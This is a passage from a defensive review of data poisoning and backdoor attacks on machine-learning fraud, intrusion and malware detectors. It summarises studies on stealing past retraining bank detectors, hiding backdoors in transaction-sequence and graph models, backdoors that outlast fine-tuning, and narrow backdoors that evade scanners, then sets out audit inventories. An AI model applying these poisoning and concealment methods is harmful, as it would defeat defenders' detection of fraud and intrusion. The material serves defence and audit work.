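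The adversary in the simulation had access to the accounts of thirty randomly chosen customers, as someone might after infecting the customers' devices. They could see the victims' past transfers and make new ones in their names, but they couldn't directly alter the training data or the labels. They tested each transfer on a substitute detector and sent only those it approved. If the bank's detector flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account, which protected the victim from further fraud. Otherwise, the transfer entered the training data labeled as legitimate.

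Each simulation lasted two months, with the detector retraining every week or every two weeks. In some simulations the adversary knew nothing about the detector, in others they knew its features and retraining schedule, and in the rest they knew everything, including the model and its training data. Paladini and colleagues also varied how greedily the adversary behaved, and averaged three runs for each combination.

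The table gives the results for two-weekly retraining. Thefts are totals across all thirty victims, and "limited knowledge" covers the lower two levels.

| Detector | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Theft, limited knowledge (€ thousand) | Theft, full knowledge (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84–91% | 42–105 | 265–347 |
| Active learning | 83–90% | 47–63 | 213–328 |
| XGBoost | 62–77% | 117–265 | 363–468 |
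| SVM | 57–67% | 187–350 | 836–1,029 |
| Logistic regression | 53–70% | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | 218–310 | 461–555 |

Against an adversary with limited knowledge, the detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of victims, but average thefts still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or roughly €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The choice of model mattered more than what the adversary knew about it, since adversaries who knew the features and the schedule did not consistently do better than those who knew nothing.

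No detector protected any victim from an adversary with full knowledge, because the set-up let that adversary test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector and send only those that would pass. The amounts stolen are more informative, since they show how much money could move before the model flagged anything. Thefts exceeded one million euros in only one combination in the table, the SVM against the greediest adversary.

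The simulation probably inflates all these sums by assuming that only the detector can stop a theft. No simulated customer notices a missing €10,000 in two months, though real customers sometimes do. The adversary's substitute detector also had an advantage because its training data came from the same bank, although from an earlier period.

### Whether retraining or plain evasion caused the losses

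Paladini and colleagues describe the attack as poisoning, and the accepted frauds did enter the training data with wrong labels. But they didn't test the same adversary against a detector that never retrained, so their results don't show how much of the theft depended on those labels.

At least some of the theft was plain evasion, because every transfer that got through before the first retraining passed a detector that the adversary hadn't yet affected. The rise in weekly theft averaged between 21% and 128% when the adversary had limited knowledge. That rise doesn't by itself show that the detector was getting worse, because the adversary also planned to steal more over time. Some of the larger transfers might have passed the original model too.

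The detectors had another weakness because they judged each transfer partly against the customer's own history, such as how often the customer had paid the same account and how much they usually sent. These histories left out known frauds but included missed ones. After one successful theft, a second transfer to the same account could immediately seem more typical of the customer, even if the model hadn't been retrained. A bank that retrained its model on clean data but left the missed frauds in its customers' histories would fix only part of the problem.

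The retraining schedule offers some indirect evidence about whether wrong labels were the main cause. If they were, weekly retraining might help the adversary more than retraining every two weeks, but in most cases it made no substantial difference. The exception was the neural network facing an adversary with full knowledge, where weekly retraining raised thefts from around €500,000 to between €729,000 and €914,000. That increase may not be due to poisoning alone. The adversary waited for each retraining before starting the next round of theft, so a shorter cycle gave them more rounds as well as more chances to poison the model.

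There were also very few poisoned records. Paladini and colleagues report that accepted frauds made up 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers, or about 55 to 200 transfers in the whole dataset. The lowest share in the network experiments by Severi and colleagues was 0.1%. So few records could still matter if they were concentrated in one small region of the data, as in the invented example above, and the detectors gave recent transfers extra weight. But they probably had little effect on how the model judged other customers. The study measured the attack's victims, the accepted transfers and the money, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at catching other fraud.

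To separate the causes, a researcher would need to run the same attack against three versions of each detector: one that never retrains, one that retrains with the missed frauds labelled legitimate, and one that retrains with them labelled correctly. Comparing the first two would show what the wrong labels added, and comparing the last two would show how much correct labels would have helped. Repeating each run with the missed frauds removed from the customers' histories would isolate the effect of leaving them there. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that an adversary can keep stealing from a detector that retrains on its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the retraining makes this possible.

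Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, think poisoning is a minor threat in fraud detection. They argue that fraudsters can rarely reach the training set, and that production systems handle so many transactions each day that even a large group working in parallel would struggle to add enough transactions to affect training. Two of these researchers, Olivier Caelen and Gianluca Bontempi, also worked on the study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, so they know the labelling process well.

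Their argument about volume is strong for a model that learns one set of rules for millions of customers. It is weaker for customer histories, where a few transfers can be a large share of the data, just as one machine can supply most of the traffic behind its own baseline. It also barely applies to rare patterns, where even a few hundred wrong labels could outnumber the correct ones. Under the default rule, fraudsters can add wrong labels without access to the training set if a payment gets through and the customer doesn't notice.

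### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. Before each retraining, the bank turns some recent legitimate transfers into plausible frauds. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would choose to fit the customer's habits, and changes details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the receiving account and the internet connection. It then runs these synthetic frauds through a preliminary model and adds only those that the model classifies as legitimate to the final training data, correctly labelled as fraud.

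This gives the model the correction it would otherwise miss, but it requires a clean starting dataset and a fair idea of how the adversary behaves. The changes in theft below are again for retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Change in theft, limited knowledge | Change in theft, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −98% to −100% | −69% to −81% |
| Random forest | −72% to −100% | −64% to −76% |
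| SVM | −68% to −99.5% | −63% to −84% |
| Logistic regression | −48% to −88% | −19% to −71% |
| Neural network | −45% to −92% | −18% to −59% |
| Active learning | +32% to −71% | −20% to −27% |

XGBoost did best, stopping the attack completely in four of the six limited-knowledge combinations. The active-learning system did worst, with theft rising by 31.89% in one combination, from about €46,600 to €61,500. The paper's introduction gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction in theft, but the results list it as an increase. With weekly retraining, theft occasionally rose by up to 38.70%.

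That increase may be partly chance. Paladini and colleagues also tried two existing defences, filtering out unusual training records and training on a standard kind of artificial example, but neither helped consistently. With the filters, the change in average theft ranged from −32% to +46% when the adversary had limited knowledge, and the researchers attributed these swings to which victims the simulation happened to pick. A 32% rise in a single combination is within that range, while the large reductions for XGBoost and the random forest are well outside it.

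The filters failed because the thefts imitated the victims' normal behaviour and so didn't stand out from legitimate transfers. The same problem applies to any search for outliers.

The defence worked mostly by catching the first theft from each victim. Once a transfer got through, the defended models were often little better than the original models at stopping later ones. With the SVM, theft grew faster from week to week under the defence, although the total fell by 91% in one such case and 68% in another. Paladini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is already poisoned by then, but altered customer histories would produce the same result.

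The drawback is that false positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. A detector that flags 5% of legitimate transfers would instead flag between 5.7% and 9.1%, or 6,700 to 41,000 extra alerts per million legitimate transfers. If investigators can't keep up, more alerts will go unchecked, and some of the frauds among them could end up in the training data labeled as legitimate.

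The simulated frauds were also based on the same assumptions about the adversary as the attack. A thief who behaved differently might do better, and Paladini and colleagues list tests against adaptive attacks as future work.

### Poisoning that the overall scores reveal

Cruder poisoning is easier to spot. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, flipped labels in a dataset of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest on it. The share of frauds detected fell from 88% to 47%, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2.8%, so any team that tested the model before release would have rejected it.

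The experiment illustrates the difference between broad and narrow poisoning, but its numbers are unreliable. Accuracy depends on the detection rate, the false positive rate and the share of claims that are fraudulent, so that share can be calculated from the other three figures. For the poisoned model, it comes to about 45% of the test claims. Using the reported precision of 0.38 instead of accuracy gives about 3.5%, and both can't be true of the same test set. The clean model's figures are also inconsistent, giving 20% and 2%.

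Kure and colleagues also don't make clear which labels they flipped. They write 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels in one place, and 5% of fraud labels in another. If they flipped only fraud labels, 95% of the fraud examples would keep their original labels, which makes such a collapse hard to explain.

The first version has a different flaw. The described workflow flips labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some of the test labels may be wrong too. Suppose 3.5% of the million claims are fraudulent. Flipping 5% of all labels would leave 33,250 real frauds labelled as fraud and mislabel 48,250 legitimate claims as fraud. A perfect detector tested against these labels would appear to catch only 33,250 of 81,500 frauds, or 41%. Much of the fall to 47% could therefore come from wrong test labels.

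Kure and colleagues also state that their defences restored 15% to 20% of accuracy on average, but they report results only for the clean and poisoned models. The experiment is most useful as a reminder to keep a test set whose labels nobody involved in training can change.

### Backdoors in models of transaction sequences and networks

Some financial models process a customer's transactions in order, much as a language model processes words. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such models can contain a backdoor. It uses three public datasets of bank customers' purchases, with each purchase represented only by a code for the type of merchant. In the basic attack, 10% of the training sequences contain the trigger, a short pattern of these codes, and are given the wrong label.

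The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, and whether the customer was married. None of them detected fraud. Clean models were only 55% to 64% accurate on data where guessing would score about 50%. A model that can learn so little from ordinary purchases may learn a reliable trigger more readily than a strong fraud detector would, so the success rates may not carry over to fraud detection.

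How the researchers hid the backdoors is more relevant to fraud teams. In one version, they started from a clean model and changed only its internal representation of two rarely used merchant codes. On ordinary test data, the altered model was exactly as accurate as the clean one. When the trigger was present, the models that predicted marital status gave the adversary's chosen answer 82% to 86% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figure ranged from 41% to 76%, and several models resisted the attack.

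Another version added a hidden component that recognised the trigger and switched to a second set of answers. It recognised about 99% of triggered sequences, and the second set gave the chosen answer at least 95% of the time. The altered model's ordinary predictions matched a clean model's only 71% to 89% of the time, so an auditor comparing the two might become suspicious. But two models this weak might disagree that much even if both were trained normally.

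Both versions require control over the model itself, which a fraudster making payments doesn't have, so the threat comes from whoever trains or supplies the model. The usual side-by-side trial would miss the first version unless the trigger happened to appear during the trial.

Fraud detectors can also use graph neural networks, which are designed to learn from links such as those between cardholders and merchants. Research on backdoors in these networks is moving quickly, though mostly on general tasks rather than fraud detection. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes triggers that adapt to each graph, so a defender can't search for one fixed pattern. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time even against randomized smoothing, a leading defence, and reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*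 (2026) presents a defence that examines how the parts of a suspected trigger relate to each other and how strongly they influence the rest of the graph. It outperformed earlier defences in tests on four datasets and nine attacks.

A fraud network would be a different setting for both. Fraudsters can open accounts and create links between them, but each one costs money and may attract attention. The bank's investigators and customers supply the labels. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on financial AI and found that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of real operating conditions. They also call for more work on manipulation that persists across model updates.

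## How long a blind spot lasts and what an adversary needs to use it

A blind spot can last for months because teams find most of a detector's errors through its alerts. A missed attack raises no alert, so nobody investigates it or corrects its label. If the team treats unflagged activity as harmless, retraining repeats the error, as happens with missed fraud.

Fraud teams get some corrections from customers who dispute payments, but network teams have no equivalent. They may discover an intrusion months later, when stolen data turns up for sale, and by then they may have retrained the detector many times. A backdoor that nobody has used yet is even harder to find, because it hasn't caused any errors.

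### The conditions for later use

Five things have to go right for an adversary who wants to use a poisoned blind spot later.

| What the adversary needs | What a defender can do |
|---|---|
| Poisoned records enter the training data | Restrict which sources feed training and who can edit stored records |
| Filtering doesn't remove them | Check where records and labels came from, not only whether their values look unusual |
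| They still influence the latest version of the model | Retire old records, and correct the labels of missed attacks before reusing them |
| The adversary can reproduce the pattern in real traffic or payments | Rely more on features that outsiders can't easily control |
| No other defence stops the attack | Keep rules, limits and models that don't learn from the same data |

Breaking any one of these stops the attack, though the flaw may stay in the model.

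Limiting how much data outsiders can contribute won't necessarily keep the first condition from being met. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000.

The fourth condition can be hard to meet. A fraudster making a bank transfer chooses little more than the amount, the time and the receiving account. Paladini and colleagues used fields like these and the customer's history to compute 174 candidate features for their detectors. A fraudster would have to find a payment that produces the right values for a particular customer, and those values change as the customer spends. A pattern may also stop working if the team later changes the features.

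### How old records fade

Many detectors give recent records more weight in training, so that the model keeps up with concept drift. In the bank-transfer simulation, a record of age t had the weight

w = e<sup>−t/k</sup>

where k was 4,380 hours, or half a year. A record's weight therefore halves about every four months.

| Age of record at retraining | Remaining weight |
|---|---|
| New | 100% |
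| 2 months | 72% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 2 years | 2% |

The simulated attack lasted only two months, so even its earliest records still had most of their weight at the end. The simulation therefore doesn't show what happens to a blind spot over a year.

Fading doesn't close a gap by itself. Suppose the training data contains 120 frauds of the same kind, 100 that the bank missed and labelled legitimate and 20 that it caught and labelled correctly. If all 120 are the same age, they fade together. A year later the wrong labels still outweigh the correct ones by five to one, and a model that fits its data closely will still let such payments through. It may stop if the whole group's weight becomes too small to affect training, because the model then judges these payments by whatever they most resemble.

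Fading makes the wrong labels easier to outweigh. After a year, the 100 wrong labels carry as much weight as 14 new records, so 14 newly confirmed frauds of the same kind would balance them, compared with 100 when the labels were new.

New misses can offset the declining weight of old ones. After one month, 100 wrong labels have a total weight of 85. If the detector misses another 15 frauds of the same kind that month, and they also enter the data as legitimate, the total returns to 100. If this happens every month, the total keeps returning to 100 even though each record loses weight. The total also holds steady in a detector that deletes records after a fixed period, as long as new misses replace the deleted ones.

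Finding only some of the misses can still break the cycle. If the team finds and correctly labels half of the new frauds, the correct and wrong labels will eventually have equal weight, and a model that fits them will give such payments a 50% probability of fraud. That would normally raise an alert in a system where about one payment in 500 is fraudulent.

### Backdoors in models that keep learning

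These calculations apply to a detector that the team trains from scratch each time on stored records. Other teams fine-tune their detector, which means they train the existing model further on new data. What that model learned from poisoned records remains until later training changes it, even if the records are no longer in the data.

The earlier logistic regression example shows why a blind spot can take a while to fade. The model had learned a weight of −7 for a marker, which lowered an attack's score from +4 to −3. The team can add any number of clean records without the marker, and that weight won't change. A penalty on large weights would gradually shrink it, and once its magnitude fell below 4, the model would again score the marked attack as more likely malicious than not.

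A neural network uses the same weights for many patterns, so training it on new data can disturb a backdoor even if that data doesn't contain the trigger. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They planted three kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, usually by poisoning 10% of the training data once, and then fine-tuned the models on clean images that changed slightly at each update. They defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates for which its success rate stayed above 50%, and followed each backdoor for 14 updates.

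All three kinds faded while ordinary accuracy stayed level. They faded faster when the images changed more between updates, and they usually lasted longer if the poison was in the original training data than if it arrived in a later update. More poison made a backdoor last longer up to a point, but beyond that the backdoor faded sooner. This surprised the researchers, whose theory for simpler models had predicted that more poison would take longer to remove. An adversary could also make the backdoor last longer by continuing to poison later updates.

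The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, also affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Keeping it high throughout removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on the CIFAR10 photographs from 92% to 60%. Raising it sharply and then lowering it again within each update removed the backdoor after a single update in most cases, and accuracy on the same photographs was still 91% after 15 updates. A team could easily test this on its own detector, though it is unclear whether it would work as well on network or payment data.

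A half-faded backdoor can be harder to find than a fresh one. Li and colleagues point out that some scanners look for a pattern that almost always changes the model's answer. When the researchers relaxed this requirement to allow for fading, two such scanners began to flag clean models as well.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani studied models that learn a series of separate tasks in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024). Three existing backdoors failed after two or three new tasks. The researchers then designed longer-lasting backdoors by placing them in the parts of the model that later training changes least. One of these still succeeded 82% to 95% of the time in the main image experiments. But the adversary had to control either the training of one whole task or the code that calculates the model's errors. An outsider who can only send traffic or make payments controls neither,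 so access controls on training code are a good defence against this attack.

Some continual-learning systems keep a sample of old records and mix it into every update so that the model doesn't forget earlier attacks. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if an adversary can edit that sample. Their intrusion detector learned seven kinds of attack in four stages and stored 1% to 10% of the records for each kind of traffic. The adversary added a timing pattern to some stored records and labelled them benign. Attacks with that pattern then got past the detector 95% to 100% of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

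How far accuracy fell determines whether this backdoor would evade standard monitoring, as Ariffin and colleagues conclude it would. Without poisoning, the detector was between 99.5% and 99.9% accurate. A fall to just over 97% would mean several times as many wrong verdicts, which a team comparing versions ought to notice. The experiment poisoned the stored sample again each time the system rebuilt it, so it shows what an attacker can do with repeated access but doesn't measure how long a single change lasts. Strict control over who can edit the stored records would prevent both one-time and repeated poisoning.

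None of these studies covers the case that matters most to a security or fraud team, in which an outsider poisons a detector once through its live data and the team then retrains it for months on real traffic or payments. The image experiments suggest that such a backdoor would often fade if the team fine-tuned the detector on clean data, but they provide little evidence about what happens if the team retrains it from scratch on an archive that still contains the poison.

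### Getting past the other defences

Other defenses can still stop an attack that fools the model. Facebook's spam detection system, for example, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. Spammers have to get past every layer, and because the system doesn't respond immediately, they can't easily tell which layer stopped them.

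Suppose a poisoned model passes 95% of the attacks that carry a trigger, fixed rules miss 30% of them, and a monitor on the targeted machine misses half. If the three fail independently, 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%, of the attacks get through. But defences often don't fail independently. If a team trains a second model on records that the first passed as harmless, the second may have the same blind spot and add little protection.

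A drift monitor, which checks for changes in the data rather than for attacks, can serve as another layer of defense. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied such monitors alongside malware classifiers and found that attacks designed for the classifiers worked differently against the monitors. The monitor may therefore catch an adversary who fools the classifier, but this isn't guaranteed, so the team has to test the two together.

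### Why narrow gaps are harder to notice

A backdoor that hides every kind of malware changes the model more than one that hides a single kind. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. They first tested an existing general backdoor against a scanner that learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The scanner scored 0.919, meaning it would rank a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

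They then built a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears in malware from one chosen family, a group of programs that share code or an author. They tested it on about 150,000 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. It hid the chosen malware and had much less effect on the rest. Four detection methods, including the scanner that had caught the general backdoor, failed to expose it reliably. Putting the trigger into working apps also changed other features, which made the backdoor slightly easier to detect.

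Many scanners search for one pattern that makes the model pass any malicious sample, but a narrow backdoor has no such pattern. Even a defender who knew the trigger could miss the backdoor. If the 400 families were equally common and the defender added the trigger to randomly chosen malware, only about one sample in 400 would belong to the protected family. The defender would have to check each family separately to see the effect.

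A narrow blind spot is less useful to the adversary because it doesn't hide their other tools, and it may close if the protected malware changes enough to lose the features its samples shared. The same probably applies to intrusion and fraud detectors, though Yang and colleagues tested only malware classifiers.

### Whether real adversaries would go to this trouble

Many security practitioners doubt that real attackers use the attacks studied in academic research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so practitioners have given defences against academic attacks a low priority. Many academic attacks use gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change a model's output, to find the most effective change.

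Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. The researchers argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, but academic work rarely considers cost. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

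This evidence is stronger for evasion than for poisoning. The phishing pages came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would not include pages that a backdoor caused it to confidently miss. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't yet prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

Intrusion detectors are especially hard to attack by evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the model's gradients, that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and that changing one traffic feature affects others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even less practical when the detector keeps changing.

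Poisoning studies also make generous assumptions about the adversary's access to data. Severi and colleagues gave their adversary labelled traffic from the target network. Paladini and colleagues gave theirs a set of real bank transfers, an assumption they call difficult to satisfy because banks don't publish such data. Most outsiders would not have this kind of access, though an insider might.

Regularly retraining a detector on live data may disrupt evasion, but it also lets outsiders add new records to the training data, as Yang and colleagues point out for antivirus companies in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. The adversary still has to work out which features matter and what effect the poisoned records had. Fraudsters have an advantage here because they can see whether a payment went through, whereas an intruder may never know whether an attack raised an alert.

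The sceptical argument therefore applies most strongly to designed triggers, which require knowledge of the detector's features and data. It applies much less to fraudsters who try different payments and repeat the ones that work. At the seminar that led to the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, some people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Fraudsters can find a gap in a detector by guessing alone, and the bank's retraining can then help keep that gap open.

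## Tracing who can influence the training data and labels

An audit starts with an inventory of everything the detector has learned from. It has one row per data source, and each row answers five questions:

- Who can add or change records?
- Who or what assigns the label?
- How long does the label take to arrive, and who checks it?
- What share of the training records does the source supply?
- Can the team trace each record to its origin?

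Sources that the team has stopped using belong in the inventory too, because the model may still carry what it learned from them.

### Two example inventories

Both examples are invented. The first is for a company's network detector, trained on ten million rows.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who assigns the label | Delay and checks | Share of rows | Traceable to origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
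| Traffic that raised no alert | Anyone who can send traffic past a sensor | Default rule: benign | 30 days, no checks | 90% | To the sensor and internal machine |
| Traffic to addresses on a threat-intelligence feed | Outsiders create the traffic; the supplier and its contributors write the list | The feed: malicious | Same day, no checks | 1% | To the supplier, not the contributor |
| Alerts that analysts closed | Outsiders create the traffic; analysts edit the case | The analyst on shift | Hours to days; a colleague rechecks 1 in 20 | 0.5% | To the alert and the analyst's account |
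| Public dataset | Its creators and the hosting site | Its creators | Fixed; the team compared the file with the published checksum | 8% | To the file only |
| Attacks staged by the company's own testers | The testers | The testers | Same day; a log of every test | 0.5% | Fully |

The share column can mislead because most training examples are benign. Suppose the feed supplies 100,000 malicious examples, the public dataset another 100,000, the testers 50,000 and the analysts 10,000. The feed then supplies 1% of all examples but 38% of the malicious ones. Anyone who could keep an address off the feed would also move its traffic into the table's first row, where the default label is benign. The team should calculate each source's share separately for each label and, where possible, for each machine or type of attack.

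A row in the data for the detector that Severi and colleagues built summarises many connections, so it can mix traffic from several senders. Unless the team stores identifiers for those connections, it can trace the row to a machine and a time but not to a sender.

The second inventory is for a bank's card-fraud detector.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who assigns the label | Delay and checks | Share of records | Traceable to origin? |
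|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments nobody checked or disputed | Anyone who can pay with a card; merchants | Default rule: genuine | 30 days, no checks | 99.7% | To the card and merchant, not the person paying |
| Payments that investigators checked | Payers create the record; investigators edit the case | The investigator, after contacting the cardholder | Days; a supervisor rechecks 1 in 50 | 0.2% | To the investigator's account |
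| Disputed payments | Cardholders, or anyone who controls their accounts | The disputes team | Days to weeks; the merchant can object | 0.06% | To the customer's claim |
| Old cases that a contractor labelled | The contractor's staff | The contractor's staff | Weeks; the bank rechecks 1 in 50 | 0.04% | To the contractor, not the person |
| Model shared by a group of banks | Every member bank | Each bank labels its own data | Monthly; a score on the bank's own test set | No records, but training starts from this model | To the group only |

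The last row is easy to leave out because it adds no records to the bank's database, but it brings in whatever the shared model learned from the other banks' data.

### Records that outsiders supply

A detector has to observe live traffic and payments, so the team can't stop collecting data from these sources. But the team can find out how much of the data about a given machine, merchant or customer comes from a single party.

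Public datasets are attractive because good labels are scarce. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data could reach an intrusion detector through a public dataset. An adversary could upload a dataset to a popular hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or post a fake copy of a well-known dataset elsewhere. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, exposes a fake copy if the team gets the correct code from the real publisher, but it doesn't help if the publisher's own data is poisoned.

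Threat-intelligence and malware-sharing feeds combine reports from many contributors, and the team usually sees only the combined result. Many malware detectors learn from the verdicts that antivirus engines give to files on VirusTotal. An adversary can't edit those verdicts but may be able to influence them. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues did this with a technique they call label spoofing, adding small malicious patterns to harmless files so that antivirus engines flagged the files. Even an adversary who supplies only records may therefore influence the labels. The inventory should state how the labelling system assigns labels and whether the sender of a record can influence them.

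### People who decide the labels

Analysts' closing verdicts, which look like the most reliable labels in the network inventory, can repeat one mistake across many records. An analyst facing hundreds of similar alerts may close them all at once, or write a rule that closes future ones automatically. If the first judgement was wrong, every alert the rule closes enters the training data with the same error. The inventory should count decisions as well as records, and list every rule that closes alerts without human review.

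Labels based on customer responses can be wrong in both directions. A cardholder can dispute a genuine payment to get the money back, which adds a false fraud label. A thief who controls the customer's phone or online account may be able to confirm a fraudulent payment as genuine, and the bank will record that label as coming from the customer.

Høyheim and colleagues also consider outsourced labelling, where an adversary could infiltrate or bribe the labelling company. One of its employees might see thousands of cases of the same type, so a few corrupt verdicts could make up a large share of the labels for a rare fraud. If the file the contractor returns doesn't show who labelled each case, the bank can't compare different employees' verdicts.

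Insiders can go further and change stored records, feature calculations or the code that selects training data. The list of who has this access should come from the systems' actual permissions, because job titles miss automated accounts and leaked passwords. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, describes a case at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. A misconfigured server let anyone register for the company's private code repository, which held keys to its cloud storage. An inventory based on job titles would have missed this access, which an outside researcher found in 2020. MITRE doesn't report that anyone used it for poisoning.

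### Cases outside the laboratory

The VirusTotal case mentioned earlier is the best-known poisoning incident involving security data. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family around 2020. Someone had uploaded many variants within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, they all had the same compile time, and the researchers found that they came from a tool that automatically rewrites programs. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still began classifying them as that ransomware.

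This polluted the vendors' data, but MITRE doesn't report that it created a blind spot. The questionable labels marked broken files as malicious, which is more likely to cause false alarms than missed attacks. The entry gives no culprit, motive or references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description almost word for word, so it doesn't confirm the case independently.

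Google has reported attempts that came closer to creating a blind spot. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much spam got through as a result, so the post is good evidence that adversaries try this but not that it works.

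Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each report less weight as the user sends more. Both measures require knowing who sent each report, and a group with thousands of accounts can still spread its reports among them.

There appears to be no public case of someone deliberately poisoning an intrusion detector or payment-fraud detector in use. Missed frauds do enter training data labeled as legitimate, but nobody has shown publicly that a fraudster arranged this to change the model.

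Poisoning would be hard to recognise. Even if the team finds the missed attack, ordinary error could plausibly explain it. To show that poisoning caused it, investigators would need the old model, its training data and a history of the labels, which many teams don't keep. A customer using a vendor's detector would normally have none of these. Banks and companies also have reasons to keep successful attacks confidential. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, but it doesn't suggest that poisoning is common.

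### Models from vendors

A team that buys a trained model also relies on the model's data sources, which it usually can't inspect. At a minimum, the inventory should record the model's exact version, who supplied it, when it changes and whether the supplier trains later versions on customers' data. MITRE recommends an AI bill of materials, a full list of the datasets and other components used to build a system.

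A model's name isn't enough to identify it. MITRE describes a 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, a threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If an author deletes their Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name would then install the replacement. A team can detect the change if it has recorded a checksum for the approved model.

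### Jointly trained models

Organisations that can't share raw data can still train a detector together through federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, often giving more weight to participants with more data:

Δ = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub> ÷ N) Δ<sub>k</sub>

Here Δ<sub>k</sub> is participant k's change to the model, n<sub>k</sub> is its number of records and N is the total number of records across participants. The coordinator sends out the updated model and the process repeats. The coordinator never receives the records or labels, so it can't fill in most of the inventory for any participant.

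*BRFID* (2026) tested a simple case in which three participants each trained 100 decision trees on network traffic, and the combined detector decided by majority vote. When one participant flipped labels in its training data, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points from 99.96%, because the other two participants' 200 trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones.

That figure doesn't rule out a blind spot. An attack raises an alert if more than 150 of the 300 trees vote "malicious". If all 100 poisoned trees vote "benign", an alert needs "malicious" votes from more than 75% of the 200 clean trees, up from just over 50%. An attack that 60% of the clean trees classify as malicious would now go undetected. If such attacks are rare in the test data, overall accuracy would hardly change.

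Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, ran a harder test by planting backdoors in jointly trained intrusion detectors. They used three network datasets, repeated each experiment with six random starting points and included an adversary who adapted to the defence. In the defences they studied, the coordinator has a small trusted dataset of its own. It compares each participant's behaviour with a trusted reference, then reduces or removes the influence of participants that differ too much.

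Honest participants also differ from one another. A hospital's traffic doesn't look like a factory's, so an unusual contribution isn't necessarily poisoned. Tusar and Sazid compared an existing defence, FLTrust, with RepGuard, which measures how similar the models' internal representations are. With heavy poisoning and very different participants, RepGuard classified traffic better and gave more consistent results. It also substantially reduced the backdoor's success rate when the differences were severe or there were many adversaries. But elsewhere in the study, they found that the backdoor was suppressed by knowledge of the trigger, which a real coordinator would rarely have, and not by the comparison of representations.

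They also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model and adds random noise. It reduced accuracy only slightly but didn't mitigate the backdoor, even at a strict setting of ε = 0.3. One likely reason is that ε describes the effect of a single record. For a group of 100 records, the basic guarantee weakens to about 100 × 0.3 = 30, which lets probabilities change by a factor of up to e<sup>30</sup>, too large to be a practical limit.

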